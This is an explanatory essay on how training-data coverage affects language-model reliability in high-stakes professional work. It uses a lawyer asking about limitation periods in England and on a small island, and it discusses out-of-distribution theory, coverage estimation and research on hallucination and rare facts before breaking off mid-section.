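# Relying on Language Models for High-Stakes Work Without Knowing What Their Training Covers

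## How language models are trained, and the argument in outline

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, using probabilities it has learned from a very large body of existing writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In many of their uses, errors do little harm. But people also use them for high-stakes work, in which an undetected error can cause serious physical, legal or financial harm. Examples include a lawyer advising on a claim, a doctor checking a dose and an engineer sizing a beam.

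Language models learn from text that covers some subjects in millions of pages and others in only a handful. Coverage is the degree to which the training data represent requests like the one a user is making. A model answers a question its training data barely cover as fluently as a well-covered one, and the user usually cannot tell which kind they have asked. How much this matters depends on how a program built to predict text learns to answer questions.

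### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, begins with gathering text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes the usual procedure. Developers take snapshots of the web, such as the billions of pages in the Common Crawl archive, and add books, Wikipedia and other sources they regard as good, which they weight more heavily. They strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates and filter for harmful or private content. The remaining text can contain trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

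The model then works through this text. At each position it takes in the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole body of text, training pushes up the quantity

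L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the parameters.

The sum has one term per token. A subject that takes up ten million tokens therefore contributes ten thousand times as many terms as one that takes up a thousand, and a small improvement on the larger subject changes L more than a large improvement on the smaller one. This happens even if nobody intends it, though developers do alter the proportions. The team behind SmolLM3, an openly documented model, trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages and changed the mixture of web text, mathematics and code as it went. Filters also alter the proportions by accident, for instance by discarding legitimate text in African American English. The resulting mix, with the relative frequency of everything in it, is the training distribution. Commercial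 developers often do not disclose its sources.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

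Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as refining the base model for a specific application. Developers mostly do this in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to produce similar ones. In preference tuning, people or a second model that imitates their ratings compare different answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

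Post-training also has gaps in coverage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on another openly documented model, reports that the last stage of one of its training recipes used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A program can easily mark a maths answer, but it is much harder to write one that marks a statement about the land law of a small island.

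A model that has learned to open with a direct reply, give reasons and cite an authority will do so on almost any topic, but learning a fact about one country's law teaches it little about another's. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, with post-training only giving them a good way to access it. If so, we should expect a model's answers to be about equally polished whether or not it knows the subject well.

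The way a language model generates text is another reason it nearly always replies. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary and the software picks one, with no option to leave a blank. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and it appears only when the software picks its opening token over those of a substantive answer. Developers can train models to abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, and current assistants sometimes do.

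Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this contest in ten small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model had produced any text, they compared the score of the likeliest token to open an answer with that of the likeliest token to open a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases. The test included questions that nobody could properly answer, either because no definite answer exists or because the necessary passage was missing. The scores leaned more towards abstention on these than on ordinary questions, so the models carried some internal trace of the problem. Even so, answering scored higher than abstaining on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The 27% does not transfer to professional use, because unanswerable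 questions differ from poorly covered ones and commercial assistants run on much larger models. But it seems likely that those models could also contain a warning sign that never appears in their output.

### What retrieval and tools add

The model described so far draws only on its parameters. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a law firm's own files, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question. With tools, the model can also output a command, which a surrounding program carries out by opening a web page or running code. The program then adds the result to the input, and this loop can repeat many times without a person stepping in.

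If the right statute is in the input, the model need not have learned it in training. The answer then depends on whether the right text was available, whether the search found it, and whether the model used it correctly. In one case, Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of records in which a person searched, judged the results too thin, searched again with a better query, and only then answered. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results, and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate a careful search but had not learned when a second search was worthwhile. Verma then got better results by training a search agent with rewards for correct answers, so models that search need not have this fault. A user who sees only a confident answer with a source attached will not know whether the search was careful.

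### An engineering model with stated limits

Engineers have long relied on models that are wrong under some conditions. Suppose a team has compared an aerodynamic model with wind-tunnel data and found agreement within 5% for speeds from Mach 0.7 to Mach 0.85 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and for angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from −5° to +10°. The team relies on the model within those bounds. At Mach 0.95 the software still gives a lift figure with as many decimal places, but the team treats it as extrapolation and wants another test before anyone relies on it in flight.

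The printed figure doesn't include a warning in this case either. The warning comes from the people who ran the tests and recorded the range, which engineers call the operating envelope. The complaint about language models is therefore that nobody has supplied the equivalent of the test report. It can't simply be that a model's output doesn't show the model's limits, since the result of a lift calculation doesn't show the calculation's limits either.

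Supplying one for a language model is hard. Anyone can read speed and angle off a gauge, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a request is out of distribution. Specialists use that term for a request whose coverage is very low or whose correct answer has changed since training. Test scores are also less informative than wind-tunnel results. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of data contamination, in which the questions of a published test have already appeared in the training data. A high score may then reflect earlier exposure to the questions, and outsiders can seldom rule this out because the training sources are undisclosed.

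Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for the time limit on a negligence claim in England. The reply gives a period in years, the date from which it runs, the statute and section, and an exception for damage discovered late. The lawyer then asks the same question about a very small island jurisdiction with its own legislature and a few dozen practising lawyers. The reply has the same parts and the same assured tone. English limitation law appears in judgments, textbooks, law-firm pages and student notes, while the island's may exist online as one scanned ordinance, or not at all. The second reply may still be right, or it may be the English rule wrongly attributed to the island. If the island allows less time, the client's claim can lapse while the lawyer believes months remain.

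*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest real test, though it covered much larger places. The researchers took 100 everyday legal problems from an online forum, removed the local detail, and gave each one to three leading models of late 2024 as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to name and summarise a relevant law, and two qualified lawyers checked the summaries against the law. They found hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements presented as fact, in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Those figures include errors as small as a wrong subsection. For major errors alone, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%.

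The gap was even wider within Sydney. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of answers that cited a federal employment statute, which applies throughout Australia, and in every answer that cited the state's own tenancy statute. Curran and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text partly explains this, but they had no access to the training data and did not try to establish the cause. Better models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are out of date. The relevant result for the island is the ordering of the three cities, which suggests that the lawyer would get less reliable answers there.

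### The argument in five premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. Errors are more likely on poorly covered requests.
2. The model does not reliably mark the answers that this affects.
3. The user has no other dependable way to tell.
4. Checking does not fully make up for this.
5. Those who must answer for the work, insure it or certify it therefore cannot bound the risk.

Theory, as well as the city figures, supports the link between errors and coverage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives errors from the pretraining objective, even when the training text contains no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This result applies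 to base models, before post-training or search. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of American case law, found the fewest hallucinations on the Supreme Court and the most on the district courts, where most litigants appear. If errors depend on coverage, the lawyer can't test the assistant on a hundred English questions and assume the same error rate for the island.

Premises 2 to 4 each rule out a way of avoiding the conclusion, and the argument needs all three. If an assistant flagged its weak answers, the lawyer would know when to look elsewhere, however thin the assistant's coverage. The models that Nguyen and colleagues examined carried part of such a signal, so the argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". Users may also be able to test answers themselves. Curran and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and found that the more often the most common answer recurred,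 the less likely it was to contain a hallucination. This is a real objection to premise 3, though the test takes ten queries and fails whenever a model repeats the same mistake.

Professionals' first solution is to check the assistant's answers, though courts have already had to deal with lawyers who filed invented citations without checking them. Checking an answer about English law takes minutes, but checking one about the island's law may mean paying a local lawyer, in which case using the assistant has saved nothing.

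Premise 5 concerns institutions rather than the user, and it is the most contestable of the five. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) at the University of York accepts much of the worry, since a use that worked in a prototype may prove unviable for reliability or safety reasons. It recommends building a wider system around the tool to prevent or catch failures, and compares the effort to developing custom software. If such a system can limit the harm from a wrong answer without anyone knowing how likely the answer was to be wrong, the premise is too strong.

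If all five hold, the user bears a risk whose size they cannot estimate. This can be true even when the model is usually right, as a made-up example shows. If 95 of a lawyer's 100 questions are well covered, with an error rate of 2%, and the other five are poorly covered, with an error rate of 40%, the assistant is wrong 3.9% of the time overall. Many people would call that excellent, but the chance of error on any particular question is either 2% or 40%, and the lawyer does not know which. If the practice takes on more island work, so that 20 questions in 100 are poorly covered, the overall rate rises to 9.6%, even though the model is the same and nothing on the screen shows the increase. A check that catches nine errors in ten lowers the two rates to 0.2% and 4%, but the error rate on poorly covered questions is still twenty times higher.

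As long as the two kinds of question look the same, a lawyer can't rely on the assistant for just the 95 and look up the five, and an insurer can't set a premium for either rate.

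## What it means for a request to lie outside the training data

The lawyer's question about the island seems to lie outside a model's training data, unlike the question about England. Machine-learning theory defines this difference exactly, but the definition suits a program that sorts photographs better than it suits a language model.

The theory treats training examples as draws from a probability distribution. Write x for an input, such as a question, and y for its correct output. P(x, y) is the probability of that pair in training, and Q(x, y) is its probability in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field, call the data in use unshifted when

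P(x, y) = Q(x, y)

and out of distribution when the two differ. Each side is the probability of the input times the probability of the output given that input, P(x) · P(y | x), so there are two ways for them to differ. In covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps its correct output. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from pictures of dogs on grass and then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same question now has a different answer.

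### Four kinds of gap

For someone questioning a language model, it helps to divide these shifts more finely.

Some inputs never occur in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that training data alone cannot guarantee good answers on them. Suppose A is a set of such inputs, and two worlds agree on every answer outside A but disagree on every answer inside it. Both worlds supply identical training data, so a learner that has only this data produces the same model in both. In at least one world, that model makes errors on A. The proof assumes that the answers in A could be anything. Small jurisdictions often borrow statutes from larger ones, so a guess based on English law has some basis, but it doesn't establish whether the island borrowed this particular rule.

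Other inputs occur in the training data, but rarely. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their data, includes counts of how often entities such as people and places appear in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 3.2 million entities appear ten times or fewer, and only 13,000 appear more than a thousand times.

An input can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Most questions that include the facts of a case do this, since the rules and vocabulary may be common while the combination has never occurred before. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this in models that take both images and text, using everyday objects that are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. Ten leading models did notably worse on these images.

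Finally, the correct answer to a question may change, as when a legislature amends a statute. The training data may then contain thousands of pages on the question, all of them out of date.

### Why the definition is hard to apply

The definition of distribution shift compares two distributions, so it doesn't apply to the lawyer's single question. We can at most ask how much of the training data lies near that question, and to do that we have to define "near."

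Outsiders can seldom inspect a language model's training data, and even with full access, a modern corpus is so large that it is hard to tell what is missing. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) make this point in *At the Edge of Understanding*, and they began their own experiments with a small model whose training text they controlled.

Asking whether the model has seen something before is also too coarse a test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from different collections. At least 99.98% of the vocabulary in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, occurred in each of three collections, yet the models' scores ranged from 60.8% to 73.7%. Whether the models had seen the words before can't explain that difference.

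Post-training adds a further difficulty, because a chat assistant has learned from several distributions in turn. The theoretical paper *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a reason to look first at the pretraining text. It argues that next-token prediction is unlikely to produce a model that covers a task unless the data already contain good responses to it with some minimum probability. Researchers also suspect that reinforcement learning needs this coverage to succeed, though they understand that step less well. If they are right, post-training can help the model use what the corpus contains about the island better, but it is unlikely to supply an ordinance that the corpus lacks.

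### The objection from high dimensions

A result in geometry seems to make the idea of "outside the training data" useless. Software can represent a text or an image as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For dots on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many researchers call it interpolation when a new point falls inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation when it falls outside, and they expect models to do worse at extrapolation.

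Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N training points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 200.

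Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so the paper also reports experiments on three standard image collections. A trained network turned each image into 512 numbers. With only 10 of these numbers kept, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the other two collections. The experiments did not include text, but language models work in far larger spaces. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, uses 4,096 numbers for each token.

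The objection is that if nearly every input lies outside the training data, the English question does too, and models answer many such questions well. The lawyer then couldn't decide which answers to trust by knowing that a question lies outside the data.

This is a good argument against using the hull as a test, but it doesn't affect the definition of distribution shift. Balestriero and colleagues took their test images from the same collections as their training images, so there was essentially no shift, yet the test images still fell outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions a model must go beyond the hull to generalise at all, even when training and test data come from the same distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. Some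 other measure of nearness may do better.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied small networks that classify digits and photographs. When the study compressed each network's internal activity to 16 numbers, about half the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the region enclosed by the training examples. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. In nearly all the set-ups, however, the network was more likely to be correct the closer an image lay to a training example. These networks are much smaller than language models, but the finding supports treating coverage as a matter of degree.

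### Estimating coverage

If coverage comes in degrees, someone with access to the training data should be able to estimate it. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, tried this directly. They used a small neural network to turn every training text into a point, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and then calculated the density of points around a test question q:

density(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(xᵢ, q)

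Here n is the number of training texts, xᵢ is the point for text i, and K is a function that shrinks as the distance between xᵢ and q grows. A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast K shrinks, and so how far from q a text can be and still contribute much.

The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they changed the density directly. They picked 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They mixed different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies into about 100,000 other training questions, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on each mixture. The model answered the chosen questions more accurately when the training data contained more copies and paraphrases of them. The density estimate also predicted accuracy, although it was calculated without the correct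 answers or the model's output. This is good evidence that nearby training text helps, but adding copies of the exam questions is an extreme way to improve coverage.

The evidence from ordinary pretraining data is weaker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B, an open model with a public training corpus, and cut the corpus into about 3.5 billion overlapping passages of 50 words. At this scale they measured perplexity instead of accuracy. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Pythia predicted corpus passages better when local density was high, meaning that the passages had many close neighbours. For the MMLU questions, local density did not predict the perplexity of the question, and the perplexity of the correct answer fell only slightly as density rose. When they estimated density from a random sample of the corpus instead of the nearest passages, the relationship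 between density and perplexity for corpus passages became weakly positive.

Another experiment removed whole groups of subjects from the fine-tuning data, which is closer to the lawyer's problem than adding copies. Accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently, and leaving out mathematics seemed to have an outsize effect on biology. The method also depends on the bandwidth and probably on the length of the passages, and it requires the full training corpus, which a law firm will almost never have.

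Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found that similarity to the training data tracked performance when only the language of a task changed, but not across different tasks. In the first test, they had Pythia identify which of two online forums a post came from, one on bicycles and one on theoretical computer science. It did best in English, the language closest to its training data, and tended to get steadily worse as they translated more of each post. But when they compared different tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests, none of 30 correlations between similarity and performance was statistically significant. Within a task, questions that closely resembled some training document were no easier than the rest. The measures of similarity also did not agree with one another.

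So similarity to the training data seems to be informative when the task stays the same, and much less so across tasks. This somewhat supports the way this argument uses similarity, since the lawyer asks the same question about two places. But all these models had around 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Yauney and colleagues allow that similarity might matter more in larger ones.

Someone who has the model but not its training data can instead use the model's internal activity to measure how unusual an input is. Suresh and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe this activity as a combination of learned features. They counted an input as unusual if describing the activity took many features or unusual ones, or if the description was still inaccurate. They trained a small model to write stories using text without typos, then gave it stories with a typo in every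 word, which activated nearly 30% more features. They also put typos into 5% of the words in MMLU questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small commercial model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. Typos are common on the web, so it is less clear that these questions were out of distribution for the commercial model. They also couldn't measure its internal activity, because its internals are private.

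In practice, people often use rough proxies, such as the number of public code repositories in a rare programming language, to estimate how well a model can use it.

### Difficulty, ambiguity and hallucination

Lin and colleagues describe a trend in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, in which researchers label an example out of distribution if the model gets it wrong. This may suit a developer who wants to catch failures, but it would make premise 1, that errors are more likely on poorly covered requests, true by definition. We can test that premise only if we define coverage by what is in the training data, separately from whether the model succeeds.

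A request's difficulty is separate from whether it lies outside the training data. Yauney and colleagues showed this with the same forum posts by asking whether each one was posted before or after noon, rather than which forum it came from. The posts were as similar to the training data as before, but the model did no better than chance. More text about bicycles would not have helped, because a post seldom reveals the time of day. The island question is the opposite case, since anyone with the ordinance could answer it in a minute.

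Ambiguity is a separate problem. If a client asks "How long do I have to sue?" without saying where or for what, the training data may contain many similar questions, but P(y | x) is still spread over several correct answers, and training on more text won't change that. The remedy is to ask the client for the missing facts.

A request can be poorly covered without the model hallucinating, because hallucination is a fault in the answer rather than a property of the request. The model may admit that it doesn't know the island's law, or guess correctly. It may also invent something on a well-covered subject, as Curran and colleagues' results for London showed.

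Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found only a weak link between how often a question's phrases occur in the training data and whether the model answers correctly. They counted phrases in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus behind the open RedPajama models. Given one general-knowledge question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the best of these counts could be used to pick out the correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Very frequent phrases in the model's output were also often hallucinations, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic text. A corpus can discuss a topic at length without using the question's phrases, so a better measure of coverage might show a closer link.

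### Four requests

Four cases from the lawyer's work show how the definition applies. They aren't based on experiments, so they illustrate what its terms imply but don't measure how often a given model fails.

The routine question about the English time limit is in distribution on any sensible reading of the term, because many texts cover it, they mostly agree, and the law has not changed since training.

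The same question about the island uses common words except for the name of the place. A density estimate with a wide bandwidth would count the mass of English material as nearby and indicate good coverage, while a narrow one might show that almost nothing concerns the island. The lawyer needs the narrow estimate, because the English texts are close in wording but may give the wrong number of years. We can only tell which bandwidth is right if we know that limitation periods vary from place to place.

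In the third case, suppose Parliament shortened the English period after the model's training ended. The question has the same wording as the routine one, and every measure of density gives the same high value as before. But the correct answer has changed, so this is concept shift, and the extra coverage does harm by reinforcing the old answer. One could also treat the date of asking as part of the input, which would make the request new to the model because it concerns the law on a day later than anything in its data. On either description, the request is out of distribution, and counting similar pages will not reveal it.

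The last request looks like a standard problem about a standstill agreement, a contract that stops the limitation clock while the parties negotiate. The usual answer is to add the length of the pause to the deadline. But this agreement has an unusual clause that cancels the pause entirely if either side leaves the talks before 1 June. The defendant left on 20 May, so the original deadline applies. If the lawyer relies on the usual answer, the client may lose the claim.

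The combination is new, although the law and the meaning of the words have not changed since training. Most measures of similarity would barely detect the difference, because altering one sentence in a page of facts leaves the text very close to the standard problem. It may well be closer than a paraphrase in the LMD3 experiment was to its original, since GPT-4 Turbo had to reword each one so that no more than five words in a row stayed the same. But this alteration reverses the right answer, which the paraphrases preserved, and nearby text is useful only if what a model learns from it still holds for the new case.

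In Zhao's simple model of how such an error could arise, the correct output depends on one feature of the input, but a second feature nearly always predicts the same output in training. A learner may pick up the second because it is easier to use, and if the two features always agree in the training data, no training example reveals the mistake. In the lawyer's case, the phrase "standstill agreement" may have appeared with a later deadline in almost every example. A model that learned this association would do as well on standard problems as one that learned to work through the clauses, and only an altered problem would show the difference. A model that does work through the clauses could answer the lawyer's request correctly despite the thin coverage. But a lawyer who judged the request by its familiarity would group it with the routine English question, and so would a search of the training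 data for similar text.

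## Why errors are more likely on poorly covered requests

Premise 1 is that errors are more likely on poorly covered requests, and the reasons differ for facts and skills. The island question depends on a fact that the training text may omit or mention too seldom. The standstill question requires unusual reasoning about familiar material, and training tends to favor common tasks over rare ones. When the model responds, it can also give a common wrong answer instead of an uncommon right one.

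### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives its result about birthdays from the task of labeling statements as valid or invalid, which is easier than writing them. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement and we can label those above some threshold as valid. The paper proves that a calibrated model that labels badly must also write falsehoods.

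Write |V| for the number of valid statements and |E| for the number of plausible false ones, and set the threshold at 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (labelling error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The left-hand side is the probability that the model writes a falsehood. The last term, δ, is small if the model is calibrated, which here means that the model gives the statements above the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training text.

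The inequality follows from the two ways a model can mislabel a statement. It labels a falsehood valid when it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so if it mislabels a tenth of all falsehoods, it writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. It labels a true statement invalid when the statement's probability is at most 1/|E|. If such statements make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model also places about a tenth of its probability on statements at or below that threshold. True statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The inequality has a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up only half of the labelling test.

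A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If the date is missing from the training text, a model can only guess whether a proposed date is right, and the lower bound on its error rate comes close to 100%. We then need to know how many questions concern missing birthdays.

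Alan Turing devised a way to estimate, from the examples seen so far, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of those examples whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about one in five.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, that figure serves as an estimate of the share missing from the text altogether. The model's errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once. A model that remembered every birthday in its training text and guessed the rest would still be wrong about 20% of the time, apart from the one guess in 365 that happens to be right. The bound therefore applies even to a model with perfect memory, and real models also forget facts, which can add errors.

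The full theorem has correction terms. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, w the number of wrong answers to each question and N the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of facts appear only once in the training data, each question has 364 possible wrong answers, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate is about 7.7% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. The rule that 20% once-seen facts imply at least 20% errors therefore holds only for very large training sets.

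The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so each right answer is a random pick from its options and no answer gives a clue to another.
- Users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it.
- The training text contains no falsehoods, and there is only one way to state each fact.
- The model is calibrated in the sense above.

Without the third assumption, errors would probably be more common, since models also repeat errors from their training text. The second assumption is doubtful for the lawyer, who may ask about the island far more often than the web mentions it. In that case, the share of questions about missing facts is higher than we would estimate from the training data.

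The first assumption fits some parts of a legal answer better than others. If only five limitation periods are plausible, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, and a guess based on English law may do better. The title of the ordinance and the section number are harder to guess, as birthdays are. So we should expect a model to get the island's limitation period right more often than the citation for it.

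Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model. If the calibration error δ were large, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Post-training can undo this calibration, so the bound does not apply directly to a commercial assistant.

A model can also escape the bound by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could make a model behave somewhat more like this, although most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

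Missing facts are not the only cause of errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training text, as the researchers assume, thin coverage can't be the main reason DeepSeek-V3 miscounted.

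### Rare facts in practice

Researchers call rarely mentioned facts the long tail. According to *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did badly on questions when related information appeared only a few times in their pretraining data. The 2026 paper sorted questions by how many pretraining documents contained all of a question's keywords. Retrieving a related document from the pretraining data substantially raised accuracy on questions with few such documents.

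Supplying one document should not help this much if errors were more common on obscure subjects only because the questions are harder. The improvement also suggests that some of these facts were in the model's training data, but that the model did not retain them in a form it could use.

*RPDR* (2026), a paper on improving answers about rare facts, summarises earlier findings that larger models still have difficulty memorising facts that seldom appear in pretraining, and that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. An assistant that gives the English limitation period for the island would be making the latter mistake.

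*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews similar evidence from professional work. Models can do well on standard bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. In one medical study, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. Doctors also find rare diseases hard to diagnose, so poor training coverage may explain only part of that failure.

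Badhe and colleagues also explain why a model may not retain a fact that appears only once in its training data. A rare fact changes the model's parameters only slightly, and later updates from more common material often overwrite that change.

### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which material survives this competition. They began with small networks that learn a mixture of artificial tasks. Each task consists of features, which are separate patterns that a network must represent to do the whole task well. A feature's strength is the amount of the task's error that disappears once the network represents it. Its utility is

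utility = (frequency of the task) × (strength of the feature)

A network of width N has room for N features. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest total error keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the examples and another makes up 1%. In both, feature number j has a strength of 1/j², so the second feature is a quarter as strong as the first and the third is a ninth as strong. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the examples. The common task's features have utilities of 0.99, 0.2475, 0.11 and so on, with about 0.0122 for the ninth and 0.0099 for the tenth. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks tenth overall.

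A network of width 9 therefore learns nothing of the rare task. The table shows how the share learned changes as width increases. This share is the combined strength of the features a network keeps, divided by the combined strength of all the task's features.

| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Share of common task learned | Share of rare task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 94% | 0% |
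| 10 | 9 | 1 | 94% | 61% |
| 21 | 19 | 2 | 97% | 76% |
| 32 | 29 | 3 | 98% | 83% |

A test that used the two tasks in their training proportions would show little sign of trouble at width 9, because the network has removed about 93% of the total error. More examples in the same proportions would not help, since the ranking depends on how frequent each task is, not on the total number of examples. In an experiment with 32 tasks, Huang and colleagues found no further improvement when they trained up to ten times longer. Raising the rare task's share of the examples from 1% to 4% would help by moving its first feature up to fifth place.

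A network can lose what it has just learned about a rare task because every training example changes parameters that all the tasks share. When the width-9 network trains on an example of the rare task, it shifts slightly towards the rare feature. The common examples that follow undo this shift before the next rare example, because the rare feature has a utility of only 0.01, while the feature it would replace has a utility of 0.0122.

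A wider network already represents the common features that matter most. Its remaining errors on the common task are small, so training on common examples changes the network only slightly, and the rare feature has time to build up. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches, 1,280 training steps in one case, then supplied the missing examples all at once to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost almost all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

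They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained models from the open OLMo family in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They added to this text two artificial tasks that it was unlikely to contain already, comparing two symbols according to a hidden order and adding two symbols the way hours add on a clock. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand examples per training batch to one example every ten batches, and kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing.

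Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones did. They also did well on examples they had not seen in training, so they had done more than memorize answers. On the addition task, only the larger models trained with more frequent examples did well on unseen ones. The models did worse when the comparison examples came in clumps up to 100 batches apart than when the gaps were small, although the total number of examples was the same.

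The parameter updates were consistent with the explanation. Huang and colleagues examined the part of each network that contributed most to solving the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text caused almost no movement in the direction the task required. In the 20-million-parameter model, they often happened to move the network in that direction or away from it.

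This is good evidence that rarity itself can prevent learning, because the researchers set the frequency and left the task unchanged. It is also evidence against a pessimistic reading of premise 1, since the larger models learned tasks that the smaller ones missed. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably far larger, so we can't infer from these results how rare a legal task must be before such a model fails to learn it.

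The artificial tasks in the small networks also differ from professional ones in that no two shared any features, so practice at one didn't help with another. But reading an unusual standstill clause draws on skills that a model can learn from millions of ordinary contracts. A rare task made up of common skills should therefore suffer much less from this competition than the two-task example suggests.

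### The pull of probable answers

Even a model that has learned something about a rare case still has to choose between possible answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that training on next-word prediction biases this choice towards common text. They use Bayes' rule, which gives

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

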